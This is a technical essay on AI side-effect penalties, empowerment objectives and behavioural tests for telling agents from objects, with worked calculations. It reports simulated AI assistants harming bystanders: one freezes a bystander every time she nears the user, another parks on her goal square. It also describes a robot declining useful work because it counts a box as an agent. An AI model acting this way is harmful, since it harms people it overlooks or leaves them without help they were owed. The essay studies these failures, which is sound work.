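In the grid simulations by Yang and colleagues, the assistant's objective leaves out the bystander. The grid contains walls and boxes that only the assistant can move. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained the assistant with one of two objectives. Under goal inference, it works out where the user is going and helps them get there. Under empowerment maximization, it tries to increase the user's influence over what happens next.

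They measured that influence, for the bystander as well, as

E = I(A; S_H | S₀ = s)

This is the mutual information between a person's actions A over the next H steps and the final state S_H, starting from state s. It measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The experiments used three steps. For a one-step example, suppose a person picks one of four directions at random and each leads to a different square. The mutual information is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, so that trying either leaves her where she is, it falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero.

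The researchers added up the bystander's empowerment over each run and compared it with her total when the assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left her with less empowerment than the random one did. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for each figure except the highest, where it is about 2.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
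|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of harm is a general phenomenon. The figures support that less well than they seem to, because a layout counts as harmful however little influence the bystander lost. If the assistant helped her by accident as often as it hurt her, and exact ties were rare, about 50% of layouts would count. Only the 96% is far above that, and two of the figures are well below it. The comparison is also with an assistant that acts at random rather than one that does nothing. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably do so sometimes, which would make a trained assistant look better by comparison and may partly explain the 27%.

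In some layouts, the harm was still serious. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the run while she kept trying to reach it. In another, the assistant arranged the boxes to form a narrow gap and then stood in it. When the goal-inference assistant was able to freeze her, it did so every time she tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

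In these experiments, the assistant can see the bystander but its objective leaves her out, just as it would if she had not been detected. Seeing her can still change the assistant's behaviour, because it can time the freezing to her movements. An assistant that could not see her would get in her way only by chance.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of 110 layouts. The new objective gave her more influence in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, she reached her goals more often and the user less often. So including a person in the objective helps, but it doesn't guarantee her much, even when her empowerment has the same weight as the user's.

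### Penalties that need no list of people

A penalty based on the machine's own abilities might protect the resident by accident, whether or not the robot has registered her.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on which states the machine can still reach:

penalty = β · (1 ÷ |S|) · Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

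Here c is the current state, and b is the baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the machine had done nothing. R(c; s) measures how easily the machine can get from c to another state s. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all |S| possible states, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the undiscounted form, R depends only on whether the machine can ever reach s, so the penalty covers only irreversible changes. In the discounted form, R also falls a little with each extra step needed to reach s.

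Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states:

penalty = λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the machine could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is high when an action changes how well the machine could pursue many auxiliary goals. Those goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the paper's tests.

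In one of these tests, a person paces back and forth between the agent and its goal, and if the agent bumps into her, she disappears from the grid. An agent without a penalty walked straight into her. Agents with either kind of penalty went around her and still reached the goal, although nobody had told them to protect her. They probably did so because removing her makes every state that contains her unreachable, and many random goals involve such states.

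This protection can cover a person the agent has not classified, as long as she is part of the state it observes. Herzberg met that condition in the Tempe crash, where the software detected her but mislabelled her. However, the penalty can still fail in a moving car because it compares each action with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash, so such a penalty ignores any damage the crash would have caused anyway. By the same logic, if a car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, hitting her is part of the baseline and incurs no penalty.

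### The doorway again

In the laundry room, a reachability penalty can protect the doorway even if the robot doesn't detect anyone, but whether it does depends on how the robot blocks the doorway.

A robot waiting in the doorway can drive away at any time, so it can still reach every state. The undiscounted penalty is therefore zero, and the robot blocks the doorway. The discounted form hardly changes this. With the paper's discount of 0.99 per step, a robot that ended up three steps further from everywhere would lose at most 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03 in reachability. For the penalty to outweigh the 3 units the robot saves, β would have to be about 100, which would also discourage a lot of ordinary driving. The penalty fails because it measures where the robot can go, and blocking the doorway doesn't restrict the robot's own movement.

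Now suppose the robot saves the same 3 units by wedging a crate in the doorway, and it cannot move the crate again. If the doorway is clear in half of all possible states, the robot can no longer reach that half. The average loss is 0.5, so the robot leaves the doorway clear if β is above 6.

| Objective | Wait in the doorway | Wedge a crate in it |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Blocks it | Blocks it |
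| Weighted sum, resident registered | Leaves it clear | Leaves it clear |
| Weighted sum, resident missing | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Undiscounted relative reachability, β = 10 | Blocks it | Leaves it clear |

Attainable utility preservation should give similar results, because a robot that can drive off on the next step has lost very little of its ability to pursue other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other scoring functions and adjusts λ during use to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur, but it does not change whose abilities count. Adjusting λ might still help the resident if someone reports that she was shut in and the system counts that as undesirable.

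People whose abilities differ from the machine's get less of this accidental protection. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding a machine for remaining able to reach every possible goal state. No goal is missing from the distribution, but the machine itself has to be able to reach them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of this in a simulated shared kitchen. It worked when the next cook had the same abilities as the machine, which learned to close the fridge so that the food didn't spoil. When the next cook had an allergy, the machine wiped up the peanuts but did not disinfect the kitchen, because wiping would have been enough for the machine itself. As a result, the next cook could not cook at all.

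These penalties can also make agents interfere with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents with either kind of penalty took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. Using inaction as the baseline solved this, because the customer would have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing.

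### Reachable, but not by her own actions

Yang and colleagues object that measures of this kind can miss a loss of influence even when every state remains reachable. Suppose the robot stays in the laundry-room doorway but moves aside for one minute every hour. The resident can still get out eventually, so a measure based only on whether she can ever reach the corridor shows no loss. But for the other 59 minutes, walking to the door and staying where she is have the same result. Over a short horizon, her choice carries no information about where she will be, instead of the 1 bit it would carry if the doorway were clear.

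The objection is sound, but their own estimate captures only part of this. To calculate it, they try each of the bystander's possible first moves many times and let everyone, including the assistant, move at random after that. This picks up boxes already in her way, but not how a trained assistant would respond to what she does next.

Empowerment also doesn't measure which options a person has. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent replaced the sushi with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same. Likewise, a resident who loses access to the laundry room and gains access to a broom cupboard may have as many bits of empowerment as before.

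A more basic difficulty is that the robot can't calculate empowerment for someone it has not registered, because it needs to know where she is and what she can do. Relative reachability needs neither, so it can protect her from the crate, but for the same reason it can't account for the robot itself being in her way. A designer could combine the two, using a weighted sum for the people the robot has registered and a reachability penalty for everyone else. The robot would then avoid wedging crates in doorways even when the rooms behind them were empty, but it could still park in front of a resident it had missed.

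## Telling agents from objects by how they behave

If cameras fail to recognise a resident as a person, the way she moves may still show that she is one. For example, she might walk round a laundry trolley, continue to the lift and wait there, which an empty trolley rolling down a ramp would not do. Software that could detect this difference could register people without relying on their shape, but it is hard to specify exactly what the software should check.

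### The intentional stance

Most proposals start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) described three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. With this stance, a robot that sees a resident press the lift button can predict, without knowing anything about her muscles, that she will wait by the door.

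*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to show when this strategy is useful. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, whereas an observer who supposes that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, the goal is much simpler than the rule. The program AlphaGo picks its moves in the board game Go using a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

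Dennett saw that his strategy of predicting things by treating them as rational agents could also be applied to ordinary objects. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants only to stay where it is. He excluded it because attributing that desire to the lectern does not improve anyone's predictions, since everyone already knew it would stay put. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) presents a framework in which every system with inputs and outputs has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be a trivial one. The framework assumes an observer who already knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, so watching for longer would not rule these descriptions out.

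A test therefore has to show whether describing something by its goals is better than the alternatives. The philosopher Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that it is better when a goal unifies behaviors that otherwise seem unrelated. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by different sights or smells, and a purely physiological account is unlikely to reveal that they share the goal of finding food. An account of a thermostat's one switch covers everything it does, so a goal would have nothing to unify.

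### The agent-or-device calculation

Orseau and his co-authors turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes it, and an agent if a goal does. Any system can be described either way, so they calculate which description makes the observed movements more probable.

Their test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a walker moves up, down, left or right. The device description looks only at the walker's context, which consists of the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. There are 24 possible contexts. A rule gives each of the four moves some probability in each context, and Orseau and colleagues average over all such rules:

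M_d = the product over contexts c of 3! · (T_c1! · T_c2! · T_c3! · T_c4!) ÷ (T_c + 3)!

Here T_c is the number of steps the walker took in context c, and T_c1 to T_c4 are the numbers of times it chose each of the four moves there.

The agent description supposes that the walker wants to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon u, the software works out the best move or moves from every square. It assumes that the walker chooses a best move with some fixed probability, and averages over all values of that probability. If the walker takes T steps, of which T⁺ are best moves, the result is

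π_u = B · W ÷ ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺))

C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. B and W share the probability out among equally good or equally bad moves. Each best step contributes a factor of 1 ÷ (number of best moves) to B, and each other step contributes 1 ÷ (number of other moves) to W. The four balloons get equal weight:

M_g = ¼ · (π_red + π_green + π_blue + π_magenta)

Before any movement, the software gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

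P(agent) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

Suppose that a walker takes six steps straight towards the red balloon, that each step is the only best move, and that all six fall in the same context. For the red balloon, B and W are both 1 and C(6, 6) = 1, so π_red = 1/7. If every step is wrong for the other three balloons, each of those has π = (1/3)⁶ ÷ 7 ≈ 0.0002, which hardly matters. Then

M_g ≈ ¼ × 1/7 ≈ 0.036

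M_d = 3! × 6! ÷ 9! = 1/84 ≈ 0.012

P(agent) ≈ 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.012) = 0.75.

The goal description predicts the walker's moves better because it leaves the software less to learn. Once the software has guessed the right balloon, it only has to learn how often the walker moves correctly, whereas with the device description it has to learn which of four moves goes with the context. By the sixth step, the goal description gives the correct move a probability of 6/7 and the device description gives it 6/9. The same formulas give P(agent) = 0.5 after one step, 0.58 after three and 0.90 after twelve.

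The result depends heavily on which goals are listed. If the walker is heading for a fifth place that nobody listed, and each of her six steps is wrong for all four balloons, M_g falls to about 0.0002 and P(agent) to 0.016. The software then rates her as almost certainly a device, even though she walked just as purposefully.

### What the grid-world experiments found

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six kinds of movement.

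| Movement | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Near 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Above 0.99 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Above 0.99 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Near 0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | Near 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These results match most people's intuitions, and the third is encouraging because real people dawdle and take detours. For the fifth, the researchers had to allow the walker to change its goal occasionally. Otherwise, the device description fitted the same movements far better.

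The circling and wall-following results are more worrying for a delivery robot. A resident who walks laps of the corridor for exercise moves in circles, and one with poor eyesight may follow the wall with her hand. Both have goals, but "get some exercise" and "find the way by touch" are not places, so a list of destinations leaves them out. A designer could add them, but no list would cover everything people do.

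Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is relative to the observer's assumptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that, for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether they are goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. In Dennett's more moderate view, an observer is free to choose a stance, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective matter. The fifth destination example fits Dennett's view better, since a richer list of goals would predict that walker's steps more accurately, although a robot in a corridor has only the list its designers gave it.

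The calculation also assumes that the walker has already been picked out. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, treats this as a problem to solve first, because an observer cannot attribute a series of actions to an agent without knowing that the same thing performed all of them. Biehl proposes identifying such a thing by whether each part of it makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also meet this criterion, so meeting it makes something only a candidate agent. In a robot, the detection and tracking systems pick out the walker. A tracker that started a new record after every step would leave P(agent) at 0.5 indefinitely. Uber's software, which restarted its record whenever Herzberg's label changed, would have weakened a behavioural test in the same way.

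### Is behaviour enough?

Someone might still argue that a good enough behavioural test is all that an option-preservation penalty needs:

1. The penalty protects what others can still do, and only agents have options to protect. A coat stand loses nothing when the robot blocks its way.
2. Agency shows in behaviour, because agents act on their goals.
3. Therefore a behavioural test finds everyone who needs the penalty's protection.

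The argument is attractive partly because a behavioural test ignores appearance. A child or a wheelchair user goes to the lift as purposefully as anyone else, so the test might find people whom a detector misses because they are small or have an unusual outline.

The two premises are both true only if "agent" means something different in each. If an agent is something that is pursuing a goal right now, a resident asleep in the laundry room isn't one. The first premise is then false, because a crate in the doorway still takes away options that she will want when she wakes. If an agent is instead something that is able to pursue goals, she is one, but the second premise is false because nothing in her present behaviour shows that ability.

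Widening the meaning of behaviour can make the second premise true, but the conclusion about what a test will find then no longer follows, because the wider meaning includes things the robot can't observe. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for example, counts waiting, inhibition and deliberate restraint as behaviour, and allows for an episode of behaviour with no visible action. This is a sensible way to describe a resident who stands aside to let the robot pass.

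Memory is a better defence. If the robot watched her walk into the laundry room and lie down, it could keep the label "agent" after she stopped moving. That works for people it has followed from the start, but not for someone who fainted before it came round the corner.

The first premise is also narrower than the conclusion may suggest, because it concerns only options. A robot should avoid running over an unconscious person whether or not she will ever use her options again.

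### People who do not move

The grid world has no move for staying still, so a motionless person produces no evidence and P(agent) stays at 0.5. Adding a fifth move, "stay", makes matters worse. Suppose a resident stands still for six steps while she reads a message. With five moves, the device description gives

M_d = 4! × 6! ÷ 10! ≈ 0.0048.

Staying is wrong for all four balloons, so M_g = (1/4)⁶ ÷ 7 ≈ 0.00003 and P(agent) falls below 0.01. The software classifies her as a device that follows the rule "stay".

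The designer could add "be here" to the list of goals. P(agent) then rises to 0.86 for a person standing still, but also for a coat stand, because the software received the same six observations for both. The same problem arises with Dennett's lectern. A sensor that measured how a real person sways and shifts her weight could tell her from the coat stand, but a tracker that records only her position on the floor misses these movements.

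A test based on behaviour gives the same result for a sleeping person as for a standing one, and the sleeper moves even less. Even a doctor can misjudge a person who appears unconscious. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Patients were given instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" while their brain activity was recorded with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in the recordings. A patient who imagines playing tennis for several minutes because someone asked her to is pursuing a goal, but an observer at the bedside would see no sign of it.

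The 25% is a poor estimate for all such patients, because the sample was one of convenience and the share ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. The recordings also miss many people, since they showed a response in only 38% of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. *Can she hear me?*, a later paper, gives a figure of up to one in four for patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which a person is awake but shows no sign of awareness. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply about one in five for patients in that state or in a coma. The rest of the 241 showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Even one in five is high enough to undermine the idea that agency is always visible in behaviour.

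### A baby, a dog and another robot

A baby in a pram moves wherever the pram goes. The pram's path fits the pursuit of a goal well, but the goal belongs to whoever is pushing it, so the software would count one agent where there are two people. A crawling baby provides more evidence, but she may head for a toy, lose interest and turn towards a shoe. The version of the calculation that allows for changes of goal can handle this if the changes are rare, but each change makes her path less probable as the pursuit of goals, and her movements may end up looking random.

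A dog easily passes a behavioural test for agency. It goes round the trolley, waits at the door and runs to its owner by different routes, which is the kind of varied behaviour towards a single goal that Bennett had in mind. A second delivery robot would probably do better than the dog or a resident, because it takes the shortest path and doesn't stop to talk.

Whether these are errors depends on what the designers want to protect. A dog has options of its own, and blocking the other robot may delay somebody's parcel. But if the robot yields to whatever looks most like an agent, it will move aside for the other robot more readily than for a resident standing still.

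### Tests that look beyond observed movement

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the calculation by Orseau and colleagues is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would stay just as still if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal cannot describe them more briefly than a plain list does. The result of 0.5 after one step is an example of this problem.

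They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

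0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to left. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose.

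Two further experiments identify the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, the mouse should stop responding to where the cheese is. With enough experiments of this kind, the method can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. The proof that its results are correct assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to each change, which a baby probably wouldn't do.

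A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way. By that reasoning, if the second delivery robot's policy no longer changes after training, the robot is an agent only when considered together with its training process.

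The definition works better for people who are standing still than the behavioural calculation does. A resident standing still to read a message is an agent under the definition, because she would move if she learned that the lift was about to close. But the robot can't test this, because it would have to alter the building so that her actions had different effects, make sure she knew about the change, and see whether she adapted.

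The robot could run an easier experiment by driving to one side and seeing whether she changes course. A reaction alone wouldn't show that she is an agent, because an automatic door also reacts to the robot. An agent, unlike the door, would change its rule for reacting if the rule's consequences changed. The experiment fails at the first step for a sleeping or unconscious person, who doesn't know that anything has changed. The hospital recordings come closest to a causal test for such patients, because the researchers intervene by giving a command and look for a response that doesn't require movement.

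Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has agency, because outside conditions can hide a capacity. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out what it intends. Behaviour can also mislead when a system without agency imitates one that has it.

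They recommend looking at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule by which they respond stays fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier activity.

On this view, only Class III systems can be agents, but not all of them are. One of the paper's Class III examples is a simulated electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to recent activity, and few people would want a robot to treat it as an agent. The borders between classes are also less clear than they look, since the paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II.

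Kagan and colleagues also rely partly on behaviour. To show that their component adapts, they feed it a controlled signal and measure how the relation between input and output drifts over time. They observe this behaviour under better conditions than a corridor offers. Their argument shows that a lack of visible action is weak evidence against agency, but it gives a robot no practical way to find the agents it has overlooked.

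### Comparing behaviour with appearance

Pedestrian detectors avoid most of these difficulties because they don't test for agency. A detector that processes one camera image at a time identifies a person by their outline, so the person doesn't need to be moving or pursuing a goal. The table compares the likely results for the six cases, which are inferred from how each method works rather than measured.

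| | Observed movement | Causal test | Human appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing still | Missed | Found in principle, impractical to run | Usually found |
| Person asleep | Missed | Missed until she wakes | Found if her outline is clear |
| Unconscious person | Missed | Missed, unless a brain recording shows a response | Found if her outline is clear |
| Baby in a pram | Missed, or merged with the adult | Impractical to run | Often hidden by the pram |
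| Dog | Agent | Agent, if it learns from the change | Not a person |
| Another robot | Agent | Agent only together with its training | Not a person |

For the people in the first three rows, appearance is clearly a better guide than behaviour, even though detectors miss some groups more than others. It is the worse guide for people whose outline is unusual or partly hidden. A resident behind a tall carton may look like furniture, but walking to the lift distinguishes them from it. Relying on appearance can also lead a detector to classify a mannequin as a person.

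A robot could therefore use both methods and register anything that looks like a person or moves like an agent. It would then find both the motionless resident and the one behind the carton, but it would also raise more false alarms.

Herzberg's case shows that even this combination has gaps. Appearance failed, and a behavioural test might have failed too, because she walked in a nearly straight line towards a destination that Uber's software did not consider. In that situation, six purposeful steps gave a probability of 0.016. The device description would still have helped her, since "keeps moving in the same direction" correctly predicts that she will enter the car's lane. For avoiding a collision, a good forecast of her movement matters more than knowing whether she is an agent. Knowing whether something is an agent matters more when a robot is deciding whether anyone will mind if it blocks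 a door.

Both methods miss a person asleep under a blanket on the laundry-room floor, who has no visible outline and does not move.

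## Objects and noise treated as agents

A robot that registers an agent whenever something looks like a person or moves like an agent will raise false alarms, the reverse of the misses discussed so far. It could register a coat stand because its outline is roughly human, or a balloon drifting down the corridor because it keeps changing direction.

Treating an object or noise as an agent can harm people, though nobody gets hurt when a robot makes way for a coat stand. If the machine's objective combines the interests of several others, a false agent can change how much weight the real people's interests get. It can also stop the machine from doing something that people need.

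### Random movement mistaken for choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices of another agent, the "leader", without telling it what the leader wanted. One of their measures, entropic choice, is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps:

entropic choice = H(Sₙ) = −Σₛ P(Sₙ = s) · log₂ P(Sₙ = s)

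The measure of the leader's choices is high when the leader could end up in many different places and zero when only one is possible. In one simulated grid, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch, and the leader walked through and got its apple. In another grid, the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers with a short horizon and a high weight on later steps blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had few choices inside.

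Entropy doesn't depend on why the leader's position is uncertain. Take an invented example, in which the wind blows a leaf to one of four neighbouring cells with equal probability, and a person is equally likely to step to any of the four. Both have an entropy of

−4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits.

Empowerment, which Yang and colleagues used to measure the bystander's influence, separates them, because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions A are known:

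empowerment = H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A)

The full definition takes the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The leaf has no actions that make a difference, so the second term is also 2 bits and the leaf's empowerment is zero. For the person, the second term is zero, so her empowerment is 2 bits. The table adds two more invented cases, calculated in the same way.

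| What moves | Entropy of the next cell | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, blown to any of four cells | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Person, equally likely to choose any of four | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Person on ice, who goes where she chose 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% | 2 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Person who steps towards the lift 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |

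The resident in the last row could go anywhere, but her entropy is about an eighth of the leaf's because she nearly always goes to the lift. A delivery robot that used entropy to decide whose options to protect would give the leaf priority over her.

Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this mistake by naming the leader in advance. In one of their experiments, a game of tag, three helpers learn to shield the leader from pursuers. The pursuers also have choices, and only the researchers' instruction determines whose choices count. A designer makes the mistake by applying the measure to the wrong thing, such as everything that moves in a corridor.

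A designer could also make this mistake in a less obvious way. When two agents share an environment, the paper's formula uses the state of the whole environment and removes only the variety that comes from the helper's own actions. If that state included the leaf, the leaf's 2 bits would count as the leader's choice, and the helper could earn more reward by opening a window.

Empowerment doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone first has to decide which actions belong to whom. If the software recorded each movement of the leaf as an action called "go left" or "go right", knowing the action would remove all uncertainty about the next cell, and the leaf would score 2 bits like the person. The list of actions is what separates the leaf from the person, so empowerment can't be used to discover that difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that estimating another agent's empowerment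 requires access to its possible actions and to a simulator of the environment. They count this as a drawback because they want a helper that learns from observation alone.

Approximations can bring the mistake back even when the list is right. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, replaces it with the variance of the final states that a random policy reaches, according to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). The leaf's position varies exactly as much as that of a person who steps at random.

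The agent-or-device calculation could screen out most leaves before the robot measures anyone's options, since it gave a randomly moving walker only an 8% chance of being an agent. The robot could also measure the wind and subtract its effect, as the helper's formula subtracts the helper's own actions. That works for a leaf in a steady draught but not for causes the robot can't sense.

### A mannequin among the people

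False entries do a different kind of damage when a machine combines the power of several people into one number. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a number for a robot to increase. They start from each person's own power, in bits:

I_h = log₂ Σ_g (C_g)^ζ

C_g is the probability that person h attains goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals she can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any one of 16 goals for certain has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The combined power of everyone is

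P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

A person's term in the sum shrinks as her power grows, so the total depends mostly on the people with the least power. The parameter ξ sets the strength of this effect.

The proof behind this formula requires only that ξ is above zero. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham recommended a value of at least 1 and used 1 themselves. At that value, the robot can't make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options by giving more power to one other person who already has at least 1 bit, however much it gives.

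The following figures apply the formula with ξ = 1 and do not come from either paper. Suppose three residents have 4 bits each, and the robot could give each of them one more:

before: P = −log₂(3 × 2⁻⁴) ≈ 2.42

after: P = −log₂(3 × 2⁻⁵) ≈ 3.42

The total rises by exactly 1. Now suppose the robot also counts a mannequin, which has 0 bits because it can't affect anything. It adds 2⁰ = 1 to the sum:

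before: P = −log₂(3 × 2⁻⁴ + 1) ≈ −0.25

after: P = −log₂(3 × 2⁻⁵ + 1) ≈ −0.13

The same improvement for the same three people now raises the total by only about 0.12. Even if the robot gave them unlimited power, the total could rise only to zero, a gain of 0.25.

A higher ξ protects the least powerful people more strongly, but it also makes the formula more sensitive to a mannequin:

| ξ | Gain without the mannequin | Gain with it | Share that remains |
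|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.013 | 0.6% |

The smaller gain does not by itself change the behavior of a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action. The mannequin adds the same 1 to the sum whatever the robot does, so an action that helps the residents still scores higher than one that doesn't.

Heitzig and Potham's robot, however, doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. They have it choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, because their measure may miss something important about power. The odds between two actions are 2^(β × difference in score), and their 2025 grid-world experiment used β = 5. Suppose the robot chooses between helping the three residents and doing nothing, the episode then ends, and the remaining parameters of the formula are 1. The odds of helping are 2⁵ = 32 to 1 (97%) without the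 mannequin and about 1.5 to 1 (60%) with it.

Dilution would also matter if a designer added this total to a reward for delivering parcels. A delivery bonus of 0.5 is less than the residents' gain of 1 but more than the diluted gain of 0.12, so the robot would deliver the parcel instead of helping the residents.

The effect is worse if the robot believes it can help the mannequin. Raising the mannequin from 0 bits to 1 would increase the total by 0.79, more than six times as much as giving all three residents another bit. A robot that thought the mannequin might want to use the lift could hold the door for it while the residents waited.

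The dilution is worst when the robot counts the mannequin as human but correctly predicts that it will never do anything. The dilution can be smaller if the robot instead assumes that the mannequin can walk about like anyone else. It might then give the mannequin 4 bits, and helping the three residents would raise the total by 0.68.

Heitzig and Potham consider a case in which each of k outcomes is equally likely whatever the person does. With ζ = 2, the person's power is then −log₂ k, so the leaf would score −2 bits, compared with 2 bits on entropy. It would dilute the residents' gain to about 0.03, even more than the mannequin does. This case counts only the final outcomes as possible goals. Under the paper's main definition, the present state always counts as an attained goal, so no score falls below zero and the leaf would have at most 0.3 bits.

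The formula can't correct for false entries, because the paper takes the set of humans as given. One of its axioms, anonymity, requires the total to depend only on how power is distributed, so the formula can't treat a doubtful entry differently from a certain one. The problem arises in the example above with only one corridor and one mannequin, although according to the paper's conclusion, identifying "who counts as human" is likely to become an issue "in very large contexts".

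Mistaking an object for a person does damage when the object is powerless but hardly matters when it is very powerful. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful human leave the total unchanged, and adding a very powerful one changes it very little. If the robot mistook a second delivery robot with 10 bits for a resident, the residents' gain would fall only from 1 to 0.99.

Dropping everything with 0 bits would exclude the mannequin, but it could also exclude an unconscious resident, who may have 0 bits until someone helps her. The formula gives the most weight to the people with the least power for the sake of people like her.

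### The box that might want to stay

A false entry can also make a robot refuse to do something useful. Suppose a box blocks the storage unit where a resident's parcel should go. The robot would earn 3 units of reward for moving the box and delivering the parcel. It uses the weighted sum of its own reward and others' prospects that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose, but its list of others includes the box. The box's value function is 20 if it stays in place and 0 if anyone moves it.

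With equal weights, leaving the box scores 0 + 20 = 20 and moving it scores 3 + 0 = 3, so the robot leaves the box alone and the resident doesn't get her parcel. Lowering the weight on the box's supposed desire to stay put changes this only if the weight falls below 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. These numbers are invented, but the desire fits everything the box has done, just as it fits Dennett's lectern. A system that learned value functions by watching how things behave could easily infer it.

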